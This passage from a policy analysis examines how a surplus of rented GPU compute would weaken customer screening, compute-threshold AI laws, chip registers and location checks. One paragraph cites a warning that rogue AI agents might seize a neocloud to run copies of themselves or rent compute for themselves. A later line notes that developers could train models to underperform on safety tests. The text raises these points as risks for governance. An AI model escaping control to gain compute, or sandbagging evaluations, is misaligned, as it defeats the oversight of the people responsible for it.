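SemiAnalysis's security tests give some indirect evidence. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) describes tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026, in the middle of the shortage. The testers found simple flaws that were already public, some for more than three years. The flaws exposed information about other customers, including banks, universities, AI labs and a national intelligence agency. At one provider, a customer could have taken control of another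 customer's machines.

Some of these companies neglected basic precautions that their own customers wanted, even though their clusters were full and rents were rising. A provider might protect its customers badly and still vet them well, but it seems unlikely that these companies spent much on checks that no customer had asked for. A glut may therefore reduce screening less than the argument assumes.

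Pressure from customers and investors improved security. When a provider ignored or disputed the findings, SemiAnalysis told the provider's investors and current and prospective customers, and it says this worked every time. The same pressure would probably do less to improve customer screening, because a bank that rents GPUs cares whether its data is safe but has little reason to care who else the provider rents to.

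The shortage also drew new companies into the business. SemiAnalysis was tracking 169 providers in March 2025 and 323 in September 2026, according to Nanos and colleagues, and only 19 neoclouds earned a medal in the latest ratings. In a glut, the others would have to compete mainly on price and convenience, and a long screening questionnaire would raise their costs and inconvenience customers.

Weak security also undermines screening, because someone who breaks into a cloud never applies for an account. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI, warned in September 2026 that rogue AI agents might take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. In 2023, Egan and Heim wanted providers to confirm that every customer was a legitimate legal entity, partly so that an AI system could not rent compute for itself.

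### Banks and DNA makers

The history of requiring banks to report suspicious customers suggests that such laws do little until they are enforced. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the US Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reporting rose sharply across the industry.

Bank screening is also expensive. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in 2022. Screening compute customers should cost far less if it covers only the largest, since a few providers would be checking a few companies that each spend tens of millions of dollars.

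Checking who owns a customer has become harder since Egan and Heim wrote. They expected help from a rule that would require companies registered in the US to report their owners to the Treasury from January 2024. But 99.9 percent of companies are now exempt, according to Randall's *FinCEN rule "essentially dead" for U.S. firms, compliance experts warn* (2026). Banks still have to collect owners' details for business accounts, although the Treasury has proposed changing how often, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). A compute provider could ask customers for the same details but would often have no official record to compare them with.

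Companies that make DNA to order are closer to today's compute providers, because much of their screening has been voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, agree to check their customers and the sequences those customers order. As DNA gets cheaper to make, screening takes up a larger share of each order's cost, and a company outside the group can save that money by not screening, which has worried biosecurity researchers for years. Yet the consortium estimates that its members make most of the world's synthetic genes, so competition has not eliminated voluntary screening.

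A DNA maker can also compare an ordered sequence with those of known pathogens before making anything, whereas a compute provider can't tell from an order for a GPU cluster whether the customer is training a model for medicine or for hacking.

### Large runs are hard to miss

A customer who wants 32,500 connected H100s for three months will attract attention in any market. The customer has to specify how many GPUs it needs and how to connect them, which Egan and Heim consider a good clue to what the GPUs are for. The customer and provider would also negotiate a contract worth more than $100 million, probably with a large upfront payment, and the provider's engineers would spend weeks preparing the machines.

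Few providers could host such a run, so even in a glut, officials would have to watch perhaps a few dozen companies, most of them in the US. A provider that rented out a cluster this large without asking who the customer was would struggle to claim later that it had not noticed the run.

These points are much less reassuring about smaller orders, which matter more for misuse. A group adapting an open-weight model with 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, as in the earlier example, would need only about 1,300 H100s for 90 days, and a group that only ran the model might need just one server. Egan and Heim's threshold would exclude both groups. They accept this gap because monitoring everyone would burden the whole industry and produce too much information to be useful.

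Lenders might insist on screening where the law does not. They already look closely at a neocloud's largest tenants, but mainly to check whether those tenants can pay, and a rich customer with bad intentions may look safer than an honest startup. Lenders would care more about a tenant's plans if a scandal could interrupt the rent. Insurers could make screening a condition of coverage for similar reasons. Neither would have much influence over a startup that sublets a cluster without a loan or insurance, and a lender that has taken over an empty data center needs tenants as badly as the neocloud did.

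A legal duty on all sellers to screen customers would do more to protect careful providers. A customer who disliked one provider's questions would face the same questions elsewhere, so asking them would no longer drive away business. The duty would have to cover resellers and apply in other countries too, since Heim and colleagues warn that AI developers could otherwise move their work to places with weaker oversight. Compute providers have no equivalent of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body that sets common standards for banks and lists the countries that fail to meet them.

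A law requiring customer screening would be easier to pass before a compute glut than during one. While large clusters are still scarce, their owners would lose little by turning away a few doubtful customers. Once they have empty data centers and loans to repay, they will have good reason to lobby against the law.

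## Laws that regulate AI by the compute used

The European Union, California and New York place duties on AI developers who train a model with more than a set amount of compute. When lawmakers chose these thresholds, only rich developers could afford that much compute. If compute becomes cheaper to rent, thresholds set in floating-point operations (FLOP) will cover smaller developers too, while thresholds set in money will start to miss large training runs.

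### Whether a surplus makes compute harder to regulate

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easy to regulate because officials can detect and count it, its holders can withhold it, and a few companies control its supply chain. A surplus would weaken some of these properties much more than others.

Large clusters would remain easy to detect because they use a lot of power no matter who owns them, although an owner might hide one underground or inside another industrial site. Finding a data center does not reveal what its users are training. Officials depend on the owner for that information, and a lender that has just seized a cluster may know little about its users.

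Surplus compute would weaken withholding the most, because a government that relies on owners to refuse customers needs every owner to cooperate. There are already hundreds of GPU clouds, and distressed sales would add lenders and chip brokers as owners. All of them would be short of customers and so less willing to turn any away.

Laws that regulate AI by compute are based on the total operations that went into a model, not on the number of chips, which would be as easy to count as before. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission, found no standard way to measure this total across different kinds of training. It recommends that developers report two estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the size of the model, so that officials can look for discrepancies. Cheap compute could make the total harder to measure, because developers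 would probably use more of it to generate synthetic data and do other work that may or may not count as training.

Chip making would stay concentrated. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC made about 90 percent of the most advanced chips made for outside customers, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC depends on. But control over new chips matters less when there are plenty of old ones. By JPMorgan's figures, manufacturers will ship about 50 million AI chips from 2025 through 2027. If governments required a safety feature in new chips from 2028, none of those chips would have it.

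### The thresholds in force

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of using more than 10^25 FLOP to train a general-purpose model, or of learning that it will. The Act presumes that such a model is among the most advanced and so poses a "systemic risk". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer must then test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if the model's abilities or impact are equivalent.

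These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk AI systems (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). The threshold is still 10^25 in the amended text (European Commission, *Article 51*).

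California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets its training compute threshold at 10^26 FLOP. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York's RAISE Act will apply the same two tests from January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Developers will have to file disclosures and report safety incidents, and those that meet the revenue test will also have to publish and follow a risk management plan, according to Davis Polk.

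| Law | Training compute | Extra test for the heaviest duties | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Enforceable since August |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | In effect |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Before finalizing the RAISE Act, New York legislators cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The new maximum is about half a percent of the cost of renting compute for one 10^26 FLOP training run. Legislators also gave the state's financial regulator broad powers to write and enforce detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance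 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The federal government may challenge both state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). New York's governor still signed the final version of the RAISE Act three months later.

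### What lower rents do to each kind of threshold

The table shows how the thresholds apply to the three developers from the earlier example as rents fall. Their budgets for renting H100s for one run are $10 million, $100 million and $1 billion. The last column adds a hypothetical law that applies to any run costing more than $100 million.

| Rent per GPU-hour | Developers above 10^25 FLOP | Developers above 10^26 FLOP | Smallest run that costs $100 million |
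|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $100 million and $1 billion | $1 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $2.00 | $100 million and $1 billion | $1 billion | 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| $1.40 | All three | $100 million and $1 billion | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

At $1.40 per GPU-hour, a developer with only $10 million could train a model that reaches the EU's compute threshold. The European Commission had estimated that such a training run would cost tens of millions. Erben and colleagues see compute thresholds as useful partly because they focus regulation on the actors with the most resources. This advantage shrinks as rents fall. The Swiss universities behind Apertus have already used almost two-thirds of the compute that would trigger the EU's extra duties. If they offered a slightly larger successor in the EU, they would be in the same legal category as OpenAI unless they persuaded the Commission that their model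 was less capable.

A threshold in dollars has the opposite problem. It would exempt the $10 million developer at any of these rents, but as rents fell it would also exempt larger and larger runs. New York nearly adopted one in the first version of the RAISE Act, which covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and also cost more than $100 million in compute, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A 10^26 FLOP run on H100s costs less than $100 million once the rent falls below about $1.42 per GPU-hour, so after a crash the law could have missed runs it was meant to cover.

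A law with a dollar threshold also has to specify which prices to use. If H100 prices fell to half their mid-October 2026 level, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $96 million at the price of completed rentals and $124 million at the advertised price, so only the advertised price would put it over a $100 million threshold.

The revenue test in the two state laws would not cover a developer with little revenue and access to cheap chips. A startup or nonprofit with no sales could train a 10^26 FLOP model for $140 million at $2 per GPU-hour and would have only the lighter duties, even if its model were as dangerous as a large company's. Few developers with little revenue could afford such a model at current prices. A bust could also leave an established lab with only the lighter duties, if its revenue fell below $500 million while it kept its models.

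### How many developers have crossed 10^25

At least 12 developers had probably trained a model using more than 10^25 FLOP by mid-2025. Epoch AI lists 33 such models, from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Z.ai, Huawei and the Saudi oil company Aramco. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of them.

The list is approximate because many developers do not publish their training compute. Epoch AI estimated some totals from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Several of the models are close enough to the threshold that an error of that size could change which side they fall on. Another 22 models might also belong on the list.

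The number must be higher by now. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Steady growth from 33 in mid-2025 to that range would give about 55 to 85 models today. If the average number of models per developer has not changed, 20 to 30 developers would have trained them. The number of developers is probably toward the lower end, since the leading companies release models more often than others.

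Regulators may struggle to oversee this many models. The EU unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By Epoch AI's count, it had about one model per employee, and with the same staff it would have three to nine per employee by the end of 2028.

Fewer models exceed the American threshold, but their number may grow faster. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The first figure now looks high, given Kaplan's statement that most Claude models released in 2026 used less compute than that. Even in Epoch AI's conservative scenario, where investment stalls after developers finish the clusters under construction, the count rises from about 10 in 2027 to 61 in 2030. No scenario combines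 stalled investment with a collapse in chip prices. That combination could raise the count further, or hold it down if small developers lost their funding.

### Moving the threshold

Erben and colleagues recommend reviewing the EU's threshold twice a year and raising it to 10^26 FLOP so that officials can concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. France and Germany have also pushed for a higher threshold to spare their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*. By April 2026 the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP within months (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

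Kaplan's figures are a strong argument against a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which would have excluded some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 unless the Commission designated them individually. Those models would also fall outside the state laws' definition of a frontier model. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, which is a reason to lower thresholds, while the growing number of models is a reason to raise them. A compute surplus increases the number of models but does not make a 10^25 FLOP model less capable.

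A law could instead set its threshold at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as one-tenth. When compute rents halve for everyone, the largest run and the threshold both double, and the same developers stay covered. But the law then exempts some models it would have covered the year before. If the richest developer loses its funding, the threshold falls, and smaller developers come under the law even though their models are no bigger.

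The AI Act requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary, for reasons such as "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency." A glut makes chips cheaper but not more efficient, so the Commission would have a better legal case if it argued that cheap compute had changed the state of the art by leading to larger models.

### Registers and location checks

Sastry and colleagues discuss an international register of AI chips, and Erben and colleagues suggest a database of large clusters that records each cluster's size and owner. In a surplus, clusters would change hands more often, so officials would need the database more. They could keep it fairly cheaply by limiting it to clusters of at least 3,250 H100s or the equivalent, the number needed to finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days. This limit would leave out most universities and small companies.

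The main weakness of a register is that it records who owns the chips but not what tenants do with them. An owner could also divide a cluster on paper to stay below the limit, and competitors and foreign spies could learn where the compute is from a leaked register. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked, set a similar reporting rule for clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. A cluster three times the size needed for a 10^26 FLOP run in 90 days would still have been below that limit.

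Location checks would help officials track chips after a sale. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometers of the server. Officials could then tell if a bankrupt company's GPUs had left the country. The Chip Security Act, a bill that members of Congress introduced in 2025, would require some form of location check on exported chips.

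These checks would do nothing about remote use by Chinese labs. The chips most likely to be sold in distressed sales are also older, and their owners might have to install new software before the chips could be checked. Sastry and colleagues also discuss physical limits on the links between chips, which would stop buyers from assembling the chips into large clusters. These limits would have to be built into new chips, but a surplus consists mostly of existing ones.

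### Public purchases and conditions on bankruptcy sales

A government could rent spare capacity and give it to researchers. At $2 per GPU-hour, $100 million would buy 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for about 70 projects that each used twice as much compute as Covenant-72B. Sastry and colleagues list steering compute toward beneficial work as one of the main uses of compute policy. Renting to the government would also give owners of empty data centers an alternative to customers they have doubts about. California's SB 53 calls for a plan for a public computing cluster named CalCompute.

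The objection is that the money would partly rescue lenders who had made bad loans, and would keep rents higher for everyone else. Governments may also act too slowly to rent during a brief glut. Short contracts would limit both problems. A government could also avoid much of the delay by approving the budget in advance, to be spent only when rents fell below a set price.

Governments could also regulate compute when it is sold in bankruptcy, because a judge usually has to approve the sale anyway. A law could require the buyer of a large cluster to register it, screen the customers who use it and tell officials before reselling it. American law already protects outsiders in some of these sales. When a bankrupt company wants to sell customers' personal data in breach of its own privacy policy, the court must appoint an ombudsman to advise on the sale. The Global Crossing sale likewise went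 ahead only with a network security agreement.

That approval took 14 months, though, which would be too long for a GPU cluster. The 20,000 H100s in the earlier example bring in about $12 million a month after running costs at the reduced rent, and creditors would lose that money if the cluster stood idle during a review. A short deadline for the review would limit the loss. But conditions on bankruptcy sales would not cover lenders who seize chips outside bankruptcy, or owners who rent to a new tenant. A duty on every owner of a large cluster would cover all these cases without a special rule for insolvency.

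### Thresholds based on capability or on the company

The price of compute would not affect a threshold based on what a model can do. The AI Act already allows the Commission to classify models by their capabilities, and *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another study for the Commission, proposes combining tests of capability with tests of safety. The think tank CERRE (2025) criticizes the compute thresholds for using a single number and for departing from the principle that laws should not favor one technology over another.

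Officials can test a model only after training, but developers know roughly how much compute they will use before training starts. Safety tests are also still immature, and a developer could train its model to do badly on them. Compute therefore works better as a first filter for choosing which models to test more closely. In a surplus, the filter would flag more models that are harmless, and the right to contest the presumption would become more important.

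*General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* proposes measuring how widely people use a model. This measure suits harms such as bias, which grow with the number of users, but it would miss a hacking model with ten customers. CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk* notes that using reach could bring more companies under the law and require regulators to learn how to monitor effects on society.

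Rules could also apply to a company as a whole, which would stop a developer from avoiding duties by splitting its work into several models just below the threshold. Revenue is a poor measure because it can be low while a company's compute is enormous. Total compute used in a year would be better, and cloud providers' billing records could help verify it. A company-wide compute test would still not cover a group that starts with someone else's open-weight model. Under the EU's guidelines, anyone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it as a developer only if they use more than a third of the original training compute. For a 10^25 FLOP model, that limit is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times as much as the group in the earlier example uses to train a model for hacking.

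### Preparing for capabilities to spread

Pilz and colleagues argue that overseeing the largest investors can address the most severe risks "at least for a time". Governments could require these companies to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find, and could then prepare in the months before others catch up. For example, defenders could use the most advanced models to find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

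Cheaper compute leaves less time to build defenses. Open-weight releases often leave even less, but they do not depend on the price of renting compute, so defenses are worth building whether or not there is a surplus.

Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favor attackers, even when defenders have better models. They advise governments to watch for such capabilities and prepare ways to restrict them early. For a model trained with as little compute as Evo 2, those restrictions would have to cover the data, the release of the model or the equipment for making DNA, because the model would fall below any threshold near 10^25 FLOP.
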